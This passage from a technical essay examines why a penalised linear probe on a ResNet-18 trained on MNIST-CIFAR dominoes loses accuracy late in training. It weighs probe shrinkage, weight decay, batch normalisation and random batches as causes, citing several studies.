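| Multiplied by 1/32 | 100% | Yes | Drop of 8.13 ± 0.80 points from epoch 64 to 256 |
| Multiplied by 1/32 | 100% | No | No drop |
| Ordinary | 100% | Yes | Drop of 6.43 ± 2.43 points |
| Multiplied by 1/32 | 95% | Yes | No drop |

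The first drop is too large to be explained by chance in which validation images were sampled. With 2,500 images, an accuracy of around 40% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

The probe without a penalty kept its accuracy, but its weights grew much larger during training. Tsoy and Konstantinov report that they were about 50 times those of the penalised probe. In their plots, the root-mean-square weight is between roughly 11 and 16 with the penalty and reaches about 800 without it. They argue that the digit features have grown so much that a regression can use the other features only by giving them very large weights, which the penalty discourages.

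This looks like fading, in the sense introduced earlier. If training after epoch 64 had removed the photograph information from the last layer, the unpenalised probe should also have become less accurate. Its accuracy held steady, so the total amount of linearly readable information about the photographs stayed about the same. Some individual features may still have been lost, since gains in others could have offset them. Tsoy and Konstantinov say only that the result suggests "a potential presence of extreme simplicity bias".

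### Ordinary starting weights

The theory requires very small starting weights, but engineers don't normally divide a network's weights by 32 before training. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore repeated the experiment with the ordinary initialisation scale. The penalised probe still lost accuracy, so the unusual starting weights didn't cause the late drop.

The drop was smaller, 6.43 points instead of 8.13, but the difference is too uncertain to support Tsoy and Konstantinov's interpretation that being closer to the lazy regime helps. They don't state how many training runs they did, but both of their p-values (about 10⁻⁶ for the main drop and 0.00062 for this one) match a one-sided t-test on six runs if the ± is a standard deviation. If so, the two drops differ by about 1.6 standard errors, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

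Overall accuracy may be better evidence that larger starting weights help. With ordinary weights, the penalised accuracies in the plots range from about 35% to 50%, compared with about 30% to 43% in the main experiment. The difference might not come from preserving random features, since the two networks could also have learned different things from the digits. ResNet-18 also normalises its signals after each convolution, so the size of its starting weights affects the size of its features much less directly than in the two-layer theory. Dividing the weights by 32 may therefore not put it in the regime the theory describes.

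### A few mismatched training pairs

In the other control, Tsoy and Konstantinov mismatched the digit and the photograph in about 5% of the training images, or roughly 1,900 of the 37,500. The late drop disappeared, and the refitted probe's accuracy rose much higher, to about 65% in the plot. That is still well short of 90%, and Tsoy and Konstantinov say that the network continues to show simplicity bias. The growth theory would predict the improvement, because the mismatched images keep producing large gradients after the network has learned the digits.

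Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a similar contrast using two-class dominoes and a smaller network, ResNet-20. When all the training pairs matched, the network's own accuracy was 0% on its worst combination of digit and photograph. But when 99% or 95% of the pairs matched, a logistic regression on the last-layer features could distinguish cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained on the photographs alone. So 1% of mismatched pairs can be enough for a network to learn good photograph features.

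The late drop therefore seems to require a shortcut that is perfect or very nearly so. Shortcuts in real data usually have exceptions, which limits how often the drop should occur in practice. However, the control doesn't show that random features survive when the shortcut is imperfect. In the control, the network learns new photograph features throughout training, and the gains from these could hide a continuing loss of the random ones.

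### Random features or early learned ones?

Tsoy and Konstantinov interpret the late drop as a sign that simplicity bias "makes the network forget the initial random features". But they also report that accuracy rose quickly at the start of training, and suggest that even simple digit features may be better than random ones for classifying photographs. This is plausible because a network that learns to detect the strokes and curves of digits can use the same detectors on the outlines of cars and ships.

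If so, the early rise makes the later fall ambiguous. Suppose that a probe gets 30% from the untrained network, 43% at epoch 64 and 35% at the end. The eight points lost after epoch 64 could come from random features that survived until then and later faded. They could equally come from features that the network learned in its first epochs, if the random ones had faded long before epoch 64. The drop that Tsoy and Konstantinov report starts at epoch 64, after nearly 19,000 updates. It is a difference between two trained networks, so by itself it doesn't show how either differs from the untrained one.

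A control experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues supports the idea that digit features can help with photographs. They trained a network on the digit halves alone, then refitted its last layer to classify the photographs in complete dominoes. It reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A network trained on complete, perfectly matched dominoes had a comparable result, so a probe can succeed on such a network even if the network learned nothing from the photographs.

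When the harder half of the domino was another digit, a 7 or a 9, the refitted accuracy was 99% for a network trained on complete dominoes and about 92% for one trained on the easy halves alone. The first network must therefore have learned something from the harder half. Training on complete dominoes gave no such advantage when the harder half was a photograph. But the digit-trained network also began with random weights, so its 61.4% could come from digit features, surviving random features or both. Distinguishing these possibilities would also require testing an untrained network.

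The timing also fits the proposed mechanism poorly. In the two-layer theory, the simple features outgrow the others mainly in a fast early phase, before the network fits its training labels. A ResNet can learn to read MNIST digits in a few epochs, so this phase was probably over well before epoch 64. Yet accuracy rose at the start of training and fell much later. The mechanism could still have operated early on, if the new digit features raised accuracy more than the loss of the outgrown random features lowered it. But something else would then have to explain the fall after epoch 64, and weight decay is an obvious candidate.

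Neural collapse is another possible explanation. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the saved networks whose training features had collapsed more gave worse accuracy on new tasks. In the domino network, collapse would pull together the features of all the training images in a class, such as all the cars with a 1 above them. The features that distinguish one car from another probably overlap with those that distinguish cars from trucks, so collapse would shrink the latter too. A penalised probe would then lose accuracy, while an unpenalised one could compensate with larger weights, as in the experiment. Collapse would affect both learned and random features.

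The control with mismatched pairs doesn't rule this out. When digits and labels sometimes disagree, a network can gather each class around a single point only if it makes some use of the photographs. Collapse would then tend to strengthen the distinction between cars and trucks, so we would again expect the late drop to disappear.

### Measurements that could separate them

The simplest useful comparison is between the penalised probe's accuracy at epoch 256 and its accuracy before training. Tsoy and Konstantinov plot accuracy during training but give no number for this difference. A drop would mean that the network had made some of its initial information harder to read, but a rise would not show whether it had, because learned features could have replaced random ones.

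*What shapes feature representations?* makes this comparison for artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. In one test, shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly. After training, a probe could read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, but it read shape less well from two of the upper layers than before training. In another test, shape and texture both predicted the label, and texture became harder to read from the last convolutional layer than before training. These results are better evidence than the domino drop that training can make a random network's features less readable, even when they predict the label. But the networks began with ordinary weights and trained with weight decay, so the results don't identify the cause. They also compare only the untrained and finished networks, so they don't show when the loss happened.

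*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024) takes another approach, comparing each layer's features with their own starting values in ResNet-18 trained on plain CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs. The comparison uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two sets of features match in which images they represent as similar. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations and changes in overall scale. The first layer stayed very similar to its random starting state throughout training, more so than the other layers. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the first layer late in training was even closer to its random state than to its state at the epochs with the best test accuracy. This did not happen with SGD, the kind of optimiser used in the domino experiment.

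These results suggest that any loss of random features is more likely in the later layers, but CKA is poorly suited to detecting whether a faded feature is still there, because large features dominate the measure. In the two-feature example, with s and p independent, the CKA between the original layer (s, p) and the faded layer (10s, p/10) is 0.707. It is also 0.707 between the original layer and (10s, 0), from which p has vanished.

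In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das and Beneventano (2026) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes. With a low learning rate, the starting size changed final test accuracy by as much as 26.5 percentage points, even though the networks fitted more than 99.5% of their training images. So a network's performance can depend strongly on its starting weights, but this doesn't reveal whether any particular random feature is still readable.

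A more direct test would be to save the domino network's last-layer features at epochs 0, 64 and 256 and fit linear regressions, with and without a penalty, to predict each set from the later ones. If the late drop comes from the initial random features fading, a penalised regression should reconstruct them fairly well from the epoch-64 features but poorly from the epoch-256 features. If it comes from early learned features fading, the random features should already be hard to reconstruct from the epoch-64 features, which should themselves be hard to reconstruct from the epoch-256 features.

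Such a test would be most relevant if it reconstructed the class scores that a probe computes from the untrained network, because many random features have little to do with the photograph's class. It would also need a second untrained network for comparison, because any rich set of features can partly predict random ones. Sharon and Dar found that the first layer was similar to random layers from unrelated networks as well as to its own random start. A trained network retains its initial features only to the extent that its current features predict them better than they predict the second network's. No one appears to have published this test for domino images, although it requires only saved copies of the network and some linear regressions.

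## Why can a regression without a penalty recover what a penalised one loses?

Both probes in the domino experiment use the same features, so the difference between them must come from the penalty. The proposed explanation is that the photograph features had become too small, relative to the digit features, for the penalised probe to use fully. A regression with a single feature shows how small a feature must be for the penalty to have this effect.

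### The cost of a small feature

Let z be a useful signal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the quantity to predict be y = βz plus noise. The network outputs a scaled version of the signal, x = sz, where s is the feature's *size*, meaning its standard deviation. (In the earlier example, s stood for the digit signal.)

With plenty of data, a regression that minimises only squared error gives the scaled feature sz the weight β/s. Since (β/s)·sz = βz, the feature's size doesn't affect the predictions.

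*Ridge regression* adds an L2 penalty to the squared error. It chooses the weight w that minimises

average of ½(y − wx)² + ½λw²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Full recovery would still need the weight β/s, and the penalty on that weight is ½λβ²/s². A feature a tenth as large therefore costs a hundred times as much to use. Setting the derivative to zero gives w(s² + λ) = sβ, so the best weight and the feature's contribution to the prediction are

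w = sβ/(s² + λ) and wx = [s²/(s² + λ)]·βz

The factor in square brackets is the share of the true contribution that survives the penalty. It is one half when s = √λ. For λ = 0.001 and β = 1, √λ is about 0.03, and the results are:

| Size of feature, s | Weight without penalty | Weight with penalty | Share of true contribution kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 91% |
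| 0.02 | 50 | 14.3 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.1 | 9% |

At s = 0.02, using the feature fully would reduce the squared-error term by 0.5 but add a penalty of 1.25, so the regression uses only part of it. The penalised weight also stops growing once s falls below √λ. The weight is 9.1 both for a feature that the regression uses almost fully and for one that it barely uses, so its size does not reliably show how much of a feature the probe has recovered.

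The formula applies to each feature separately if the features are uncorrelated, and to each of their *principal components* if they are correlated. Principal components are weighted combinations of the features, with the weights chosen so that the combinations are uncorrelated. Each component is a direction in the space of features, and its size is again its standard deviation.

### When shrinkage causes errors

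A penalty can shrink a signal's contribution without making the classifier less accurate. If the photograph signal is +1 for a car and −1 for a truck, and nothing else affects the score, a probe that keeps only 9% of the signal still gives every car a positive score and every truck a negative one. Accuracy falls only when something that the penalty has shrunk less outweighs the signal.

Suppose the correct class is the sign of a + b, where a and b are independent, normally distributed signals. The network outputs a at size 1 and b at some smaller size. With λ = 0.001, a penalised regression keeps nearly all of a but only part of b, so it underweights b when it classifies. If b has size 0.1, the regression still picks the right class 98.5% of the time. This falls to 84% at size 0.02 and 78% at size 0.01, barely above the 75% from using a alone.

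The large digit features can also interfere with the photograph features, because random digits never balance perfectly in a finite sample and the regression gives them small weights by chance. But with 7,500 examples, a chance correlation is typically only about 0.012, so the eight-point drop is easier to explain if the probe combines many photograph signals of unequal size and the penalty removes the smaller ones. That seems likely, since no single cue separates ten classes of photographs.

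### How small the useful directions must have been

The table uses a much stronger penalty than the experiment did. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, the documentation of a widely used fitting program, gives the penalty as ½‖w‖²/(Cn), added to the average logistic loss over n examples. With Tsoy and Konstantinov's C of 1,000 and 7,500 examples,

λ = 1/(1,000 × 7,500) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁷

and √λ is about 4 × 10⁻⁴. By the ridge formula, the penalty would take half the contribution of a direction of that size and would hardly affect one ten times larger.

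This estimate is rough because it treats logistic loss as squared error. Logistic loss curves less sharply near its minimum, so the regression gains less from getting a score exactly right, and the penalty matters sooner. If h is the curvature, the share kept is roughly hs²/(hs² + λ). For ten classes to which the probe assigns about equal probability, h is about 0.1, which raises the halfway size to about 1.2 × 10⁻³. The threshold is therefore about a thousandth, give or take a factor of three.

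ResNet-18 has 512 last-layer features, which Tsoy and Konstantinov scaled to an average squared length of 1. If the variation were spread evenly over 512 directions, each would have a size of about 0.044. Directions at the threshold are about 40 to 120 times smaller, and each accounts for between one part in 750,000 and one part in 7.5 million of the total squared length. If the penalty caused the late drop, some of the information about the photographs must have been in directions this small.

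The weights that Tsoy and Konstantinov plot are about the right size for this. The penalised probe's root-mean-square weight was around 14, so the weight vector for each class had a length of roughly 14 × √512, or 317. If the scores varied by about one unit, which is a reasonable guess for a probe that is right about 40% of the time, the features varied by about 0.003 along that vector. The same calculation gives 0.00006 for the unpenalised probe, whose root-mean-square weight was 800. So the penalised probe relied on directions just above the estimated threshold, and the unpenalised probe also used directions far below it.

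The threshold may also help explain the awkward timing of the drop. A direction can shrink for a long time with little effect on a penalised probe, but its contribution then falls quickly as it passes the threshold. If it shrinks fourfold, from twice the halfway size to half of it, the share kept falls from 80% to 20%. A change of this size is plausible because the unpenalised weights in the plots grew about fourfold, from roughly 200 to 800. Most of the shrinkage could then have happened before epoch 64, although something must still have shrunk the directions afterwards.

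The penalty matters even more at scikit-learn's default setting of C = 1. With 7,500 examples, this setting raises the halfway size to about 0.037, close to the average direction size of 0.044 in this layer. A default probe would keep only about 59% of the contribution of a direction of average size. Two networks with equally informative features could get quite different scores from such a probe just because one has its useful information in larger directions.

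### What larger weights cannot repair

Large weights can fully compensate for a feature that has only shrunk. But real features can also become noisier, and the fitting procedure has limits.

A large weight amplifies everything in a direction, including variation unrelated to the label. Suppose the feature is x = sz + ν, where sz is the signal and ν is irrelevant variation with standard deviation τ. Even without a penalty, the best weight is then sβ/(s² + τ²), and the signal's contribution is only s²/(s² + τ²) of the true one. This is the ridge formula with τ² in place of λ, so irrelevant variation acts like a penalty that remains even when λ = 0. For a photograph feature, ν might be a trace of how someone wrote the digit. A larger weight restores the original feature if the signal and ν shrink together, but if only the signal shrinks, it eventually becomes impossible to recover in practice.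 The steady accuracy of the unpenalised probe suggests that the signal-to-noise ratio of the useful directions did not fall much overall.

Ordinary least squares loses accuracy when it has too few labelled examples for the number of weights it must estimate. The random error in the fitted weights has covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where σ² is the variance of the noise in y, as the notebook *linear degeneracy* (2020) explains. For a single feature of scale s and n examples, the standard deviation of the weight is σ/(s√n). This grows as the feature shrinks, but the correct weight β/s grows just as fast, so a small feature's weight is no harder to estimate than a large one's. With d normally distributed features, fitting adds d/(n − d − 1) times the noise variance to the expected squared error on new data. For 512 features, this is about 7% of the noise variance with 7,500 examples but 105% with 1,000.

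A penalty reduces this error by lowering the variance of the estimates, as described in the scikit-learn documentation for *sklearn.linear_model.ridge_regression*. The domino experiment had enough labels for this to matter little, and the unpenalised probe peaked at about 45%, against 43% for the penalised one. Someone with only a few hundred labelled images from the new situation would probably need the penalty, and would then lose the smallest directions even though the network still computes them.

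A fit can stop too early when the features have very different sizes. Such a regression is *ill-conditioned*, which means that the loss is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Simple gradient descent needs about 1/s² times as many steps to fit a feature of size s as one of size 1, or 10,000 times as many when s is 0.01. Solvers that estimate the curvature do much better, but they still need a stopping rule. According to scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.linear_model._logistic*, the standard solver can stop as soon as every component of the gradient is below a tolerance, which is 10⁻⁴ by default.

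The gradient for a small feature is small. In a two-class fit with balanced classes that starts from zero weights, it is ½sr, where r is the correlation between the signal and the class. For s = 4 × 10⁻⁴ and r = 0.3, this is 6 × 10⁻⁵, already below the tolerance. The solver could therefore fit the large features and stop while barely using this one. An unpenalised probe would then behave much like a penalised one.

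Tsoy and Konstantinov's 50 restarts would help if the solver ran out of iterations, since the default limit is 100. They would not help if the tolerance was too loose, because the solver would restart at the same small gradient and stop again. But the unpenalised weights became very large, so the fits clearly continued well past that stopping point. Unfinished fits would also tend to give too little weight to small directions, so they would be more likely to cause a drop in the unpenalised accuracy than to hide one.

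Rounding can limit what a regression without a penalty recovers. Computers usually store a network's features as 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. That is ample for a direction of size 4 × 10⁻⁴. But some solvers use a matrix of products of features, in which this direction appears as s², or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, close to the limit of 32-bit precision. The 64-bit numbers that scikit-learn's documentation recommends for best performance leave plenty of room, but they can't restore digits lost when the network computed the features. In 16-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so rounding could erase most of a signal of 0.0004 added to an output near 1. The same signal would survive better if it were spread over many smaller outputs.

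If a linear readout can classify all the probe's labelled examples correctly, unpenalised logistic regression has no best solution. Scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, as in the final stage of network training, so the weights grow until the solver stops. Their final size then depends on the stopping rule as well as the features. Full separation is unlikely here, given 7,500 examples, 512 features and less than 50% accuracy on new images, but one unusual feature is enough to make some weights diverge. For example, if a unit is active on only three images and all three show ships, the loss keeps falling as the ship weight on that unit increases.

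### Why the fifty-fold weights are not proof

The penalty certainly ruled out the unpenalised solution. A probe with all weights at zero assigns equal probability to all ten classes and incurs no penalty, so its total loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. The penalised fit's total loss can't exceed this, so neither can its penalty. With ten classes and 512 features there are 5,120 weights, which limits their root mean square to about 82. At a root mean square of 800, the penalty alone would be about 218. The two probes must therefore have found very different solutions, as the shrinkage account requires.

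But this doesn't show why the weights were larger. An unpenalised regression also gives weights, by chance, to directions that contain no useful information. In least squares with 7,500 examples and noise of standard deviation 1, a useless direction of size 10⁻⁵ would typically get a weight of about 1,200. If long training made many directions this small, the weights would become much larger even if all the information about photographs stayed in larger directions. A root mean square is also sensitive to extreme values. One weight of about 57,000 would bring it to 800 even if the other 5,119 were zero, and a unit that is active on only a few images could produce such a weight.

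The accuracies are better evidence than the weights. Late in training, the unpenalised probe did better on held-out images than the penalised one, so at least some of the extra weight must have been useful. The factor of 50 compares two fits to the same features, so it doesn't show that the photograph features became 50 times smaller during training. The smallest directions may also account for most of that factor, whether or not they are useful.

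Fitting probes at many values of C would give a better measurement. If every useful direction shrinks by a factor of k, the formula gives the same result when λ is k² times smaller, or C is k² times larger. The plot of the probe's accuracy against C at epoch 256 should then look like the plot at epoch 64, shifted towards larger C. After a fourfold shrinkage, for instance, C = 16,000 at epoch 256 should give about the same accuracy as C = 1,000 at epoch 64. A probe dominated by chance weights would not produce such a regular shift. Tsoy and Konstantinov report only two points on this curve, C = 1,000 and no penalty.

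### Changing the sizes before fitting

If c is the single number by which Tsoy and Konstantinov divided the whole feature matrix, a feature of size s becomes one of size s/c, and the share kept becomes

(s/c)² / ((s/c)² + λ) = s² / (s² + c²λ)

Dividing every feature by the same constant c is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by c², so it doesn't make small features any larger relative to large ones. In the earlier example of a layer that outputs the digit signal at size 10 and the photograph signal at size 0.1, the rescaled sizes are about 1 and 0.01, and a penalised regression with λ = 0.001 keeps only 9% of the photograph signal.

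*Standardising* divides each feature by its own standard deviation. In this example, both signals then have size 1, and the regression keeps 99.9% of each. Inria's machine-learning course notebook *Regularization of linear regression model* stresses scaling data before fitting a penalised model, so standardising before fitting a probe would be ordinary.

Standardising works here only because each signal has its own feature. In a real layer, most units respond to a mixture of signals. Suppose one unit outputs 10 times the digit signal plus 0.1 times the photograph signal, and another outputs 10 times the digit signal minus 0.1 times the photograph signal. Both units have a standard deviation of about 10, so standardising divides both by about 10. The difference between the two units, which carries the photograph signal, is still tiny. The regression now keeps about 17% of the photograph signal,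 up from 9%, and only because standardising also doubled the total squared length of the features.

*Whitening* solves this problem. It finds the principal components and divides each one by its standard deviation. In the example, one component is the digit signal and the other is the photograph signal, and after whitening both have size 1. A ridge penalty then multiplies the fitted weight in every direction by the same factor, 1/(1 + λ). The penalty now depends only on how much the resulting scores vary, not on how large the weights on the original features must be.

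Whitening enlarges useless directions along with useful ones, so a penalised probe on whitened features is less protected against noise. Keeping only the largest components would reduce the noise but also discard the small directions that matter here. The experimenter would need to choose the penalty again on held-out images and compute the whitening from the probe's training images only.

In the domino experiment, whitening would test whether the size of the directions caused the late drop. It would not change the unpenalised probe's predictions if the solver finds the exact minimum, because the weights can undo any invertible rescaling. But it would make the problem much easier to solve, which would remove the doubt about whether the fits had finished. A penalised probe should then also keep its accuracy between epochs 64 and 256 if the drop came only from a change in size. The experimenter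 could also find which components improve accuracy on held-out photographs and check whether they were near a thousandth in size before whitening, as the estimate for C = 1,000 implies.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a probe's accuracy can reveal little about how much of the features' variation the probed signal accounts for. They trained small networks to recover two hidden numbers from 256 fixed random functions of them. At a width of 1,024 units, a linear readout recovered both numbers perfectly whether or not training included weight decay. The two numbers linearly accounted for 99% of the features' total variation with weight decay and 78% without. In untrained networks they accounted for only about 20%, although a linear readout still worked almost perfectly once the networks had about 100 units.

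They had expected weight decay to have this effect, because reading a number from a small direction takes a large readout weight, so shrinking the weights favours networks that put the number in large directions. In a domino network the readout needs only the digit, so weight decay would favour large digit features and do nothing to preserve the photograph features. You can't tell from the weights of a refitted probe whether this happened, because they look the same whether the digit features grew or the photograph features shrank. To tell which, you would need the feature sizes before normalisation, which are easy to record when saving the network.

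## Is it the growth of simple features or weight decay that erases the initial state?

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's theory, simple features outgrow the rest without any weight decay. But their domino run used weight decay, which shrinks any weight that the gradient doesn't replenish. Either process would make the photograph features small relative to the digit features. Decay in that run was strong enough to cause the late drop in accuracy, and the timing of the drop fits decay better than growth. This doesn't prove that decay was the cause, because batch normalisation changes what decay does, and there seems to be no published domino run without decay.

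### How long training remembers the size of the starting weights

Das and Beneventano studied a related question on CIFAR-10 pictures with no added shortcut. They train a network from starting weights of several scales, average the test accuracy over ten random starts at each scale, and define *initialisation memory* as the highest average minus the lowest. A value of zero means that the initial scale no longer affects accuracy.

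The main experiment trained 6,250 copies of ResNet-9, a nine-layer network. It covered 25 scales, from 0.1 to 2.5 times a standard one, with five optimisers and five batch sizes. Every run used a deliberately low learning rate, which started at 0.001 and fell over 300 epochs.

With plain SGD and a batch size of 128, test accuracy was 85.0% from the smallest starting weights and only 58.6% from the largest, even though the networks fitted their training images at every scale. Training for 5,000 epochs left the spread almost unchanged, so neither fitting the data nor training longer is enough to make a network forget its initial scale. With Adam, the spread was only 4.3 points even though these runs used no weight decay, so decay is not the only thing that can erase the effect of the initial scale.

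Das and Beneventano also tried a standard recipe for ResNets, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and random changes to the training pictures. Networks that started from the smallest and the largest weights both reached 94.2% accuracy. They tested only these two scales, and the recipe changes several settings at once, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. But the domino run used almost the same recipe, with the same batch size, momentum and weight decay and a learning rate of 0.125.

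### Three clocks for forgetting

Das and Beneventano argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how much a network forgets. They propose three *clocks*, which are running totals over training steps. Here η is the learning rate at each step, λ is the strength of weight decay and b is the batch size.

- The decay clock, λΣη, measures how much weight decay has shrunk the weights.
- The noise clock, (1/b)Ση², measures the accumulated effect of taking finite steps on random batches.
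- The adaptive clock, Ση, applies to optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately.

An example with two parameters shows where these come from. Suppose a model's output for input x is abx, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. Under gradient flow,

da/dt = −gb and db/dt = −ga

Both a² and b² then change at the rate −2gab, so their difference a² − b² never changes. If training starts from a = 1 and b = 6 and the correct product is 1, it ends near a = 0.17 and b = 5.9. If it starts from a = b instead, it ends at a = b = 1. The final weights therefore retain information about the starting weights that doesn't depend on the data.

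Weight decay adds −λa to the first equation and −λb to the second. The terms with g still cancel, which leaves

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2λ(a² − b²)

The difference now shrinks as e^(−2λt). Training time t corresponds to Ση, so the exponent is twice the decay clock, λΣη. When the clock reaches 2.3, 1% of the original difference remains.

Finite steps also break the conservation law, but only in proportion to η², and the part due to random batches is proportional to η²/b. Adam can change the difference in proportion to η because it scales the two gradients differently. These rates indicate how far the difference could move, but it may stop before reaching zero. When Das and Beneventano simulated this example using Adam without random batches, the difference went from −35 to about −27 and then stopped changing because the gradient had vanished.

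A separate set of ResNet-9 runs tested the clocks using plain SGD. These are some of the results for a batch size of 128:

| Peak learning rate | L2 penalty λ | Decay clock | Noise clock | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.0007 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 17.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.9 |
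| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 0.9 |

The clock values follow Das and Beneventano in using the peak learning rate throughout, which roughly doubles the decay clock. Most of the runs with a penalty used only one random start per scale. Still, the two settings with a decay clock of 0.94 have similar spreads despite a tenfold difference in learning rate, as the theory predicts. The spread almost disappears when the clock reaches 4.7. A high learning rate without decay also removes most of the spread, so random batches can help reduce it too.

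### The decay clock for the domino run

Tsoy and Konstantinov list enough settings to estimate the decay clock for their run, although neither they nor Das and Beneventano give a figure. The run took about 75,000 steps, and the learning rate averaged 0.0625, half its peak. The clock therefore reached about

0.0005 × 75,000 × 0.0625 ≈ 2.3

By Das and Beneventano's convention, this would be 4.7, the same as in the ResNet-9 runs where the spread fell to 0.9 points. But those runs had no momentum. In the PyTorch optimiser Tsoy and Konstantinov used, the decay term passes through the momentum average along with the gradient. With momentum of 0.9, each contribution eventually counts ten times, so the clock is about 23.

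A weight that receives no gradient shrinks by a factor of e raised to the clock's value. At 2.3 it keeps about a tenth of its starting size, and at 23 less than a billionth. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) uses the same kind of calculation to estimate how much of early training survives in language models. In a model with 124 million parameters, some of the starting weights remained at the end. In OLMo-7B, the contribution of the first 40% of training had decayed to zero. Weight decay therefore erases much more under some training recipes than others, and the domino recipe is at the strong end.

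The four-point XOR example shows how weak growth is by comparison once a network fits its data. Suppose each correct output has reached 5, and training continues for as long as the whole domino run. Without decay, the useful weights grow by about 40%, or by about 60% if momentum makes the training time ten times longer. An unused weight stays the same size. With decay, the equation for the correct output z becomes

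dz/dt = z/(2(1 + e^z)) − 2λz

For λ = 0.0005, z levels off at about 6.2, where the gradient and weight decay balance. The useful weights stop growing, while an unused one shrinks tenfold, or more than a billionfold with momentum. Growth probably determines which features dominate at first, because the early exponential growth in this example is hundreds of times faster than decay. But that phase probably ended well before the late drop.

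The control with ordinary starting weights also fits weight decay better than feature growth. Its weights started 32 times larger, so if the gap between features came mainly from exponential growth, there should have been much less room for that gap to form, and the late drop should have been smaller. It was not clearly smaller. This fits weight decay, which would shrink unused weights at the same rate in both runs.

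The control with mismatched pairs doesn't favour either account. Weight decay makes a feature fade only if the gradient doesn't maintain it, and with mismatched pairs the gradient should maintain the photograph features. So both accounts predict that the late drop will disappear.

### How batch normalisation changes the estimate

Batch normalisation complicates the estimate because it rescales the output of each convolutional filter to a standard size. Halving all the weights in a filter therefore barely changes what the network computes, so weight decay can't make a feature fade just by shrinking the whole filter.

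*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, Lyu and Arora, 2020) shows that decay instead makes a filter's direction change faster. The speed of this change is proportional to η/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the filter's weight vector, and decay shortens that vector. The random part of each update lengthens it again, and the length settles where the two effects balance. The original length stops mattering after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. At the domino run's peak learning rate, that is 16,000 steps, or 1,600 with momentum, which is between five and six epochs.

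This suggests another reading of Das and Beneventano's results, since their networks also used batch normalisation. Their largest starting weights were 25 times the smallest, so filters with the largest weights initially turned about 625 times more slowly for the same gradient. Large weights may have led to poor accuracy because the filters had barely turned by the time the network fitted its training images. If so, weight decay would remove the spread mainly by speeding up learning rather than by deleting random features.

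Decay can still remove part of a filter. Suppose a filter responds strongly to digits and weakly to photographs, and only its digit weights receive updates. Each step of decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction, but the updates restore only the digit weights. Li and colleagues' equations imply that once the filter's length has settled, the photograph weights' share of that length shrinks at a rate of ηλ per step, as the decay clock assumes. At the peak learning rate with momentum, their share would halve about every four epochs. Without decay, the digit weights would still lengthen, but only as the fourth root of the number of steps if the noise stayed constant, so training would have to last 16 times as long to halve the photograph weights' share.

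Batch normalisation also multiplies each channel by a scale factor after the rescaling, so a feature shrinks if its scale factor does. PyTorch applies weight decay to these factors by default, and Tsoy and Konstantinov mention no exception, so an unused channel could have faded this way. Li and colleagues fixed these factors in their experiments on equilibrium, so those experiments don't test this possibility.

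But decay alone would have shrunk the photograph features far more than they actually shrank. With momentum, the decay clock reached about 8.4 by epoch 64 and advanced another 15 by epoch 256. A feature that depended on a single weight with no gradient would have shrunk about 4,000-fold before epoch 64 and 3 million-fold afterwards. Yet the unpenalised probe's weights grew only about fourfold, and its accuracy held steady. Most of the features it used must have received some gradient or shared weights with the digit features. A random feature with neither would probably have faded well before the late drop began. So even if decay caused that drop, training had probably created the features that faded then, or maintained them for a while.

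### Random batches as a third cause

Random batches could also have helped erase the initial state. The domino run's noise clock, calculated by convention from the peak learning rate, reached about 9. This is slightly higher than in the ResNet-9 runs where a high learning rate cut the spread to 8.1 points without weight decay.

Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) explain how this could happen in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*. They proved that in deep linear networks, gradient descent shrinks the first-layer weights on inputs unrelated to the label, and that random batches make the shrinkage faster. It is faster because the rate of shrinkage varies between batches. If a weight shrinks by 5% on one step and 15% on the next, it keeps 0.95 × 0.85 = 80.75% of its size, whereas two steps of 10% would leave it with 81%. The extra shrinkage per step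 is proportional to η²/b, as in the noise clock.

This effect probably mattered less than weight decay in the domino run. The theorem concerns inputs that are unrelated to the label, but the photographs predicted the label perfectly during training. Random batches also have less effect once a network fits every example, because every batch's gradient is then close to zero.

Beneventano and colleagues also proved that noise does not change weights on inputs that are always zero in the training data. Only weight decay shrinks these weights, which include the weight on x₃ in the earlier example with one point per cluster.

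### Forgetting the scale is not forgetting the features

Initialisation memory concerns the size of the starting weights, and a network can forget that size while still depending on its particular random start. Li and colleagues found that networks trained with different schedules reached the same accuracy once the product ηλ was the same, but their weights still depended heavily on the starting point. Averaging the weights from two epochs of the same run improved test accuracy by about 2%, whereas earlier work they cite found that averaging networks from different random starts doesn't help.

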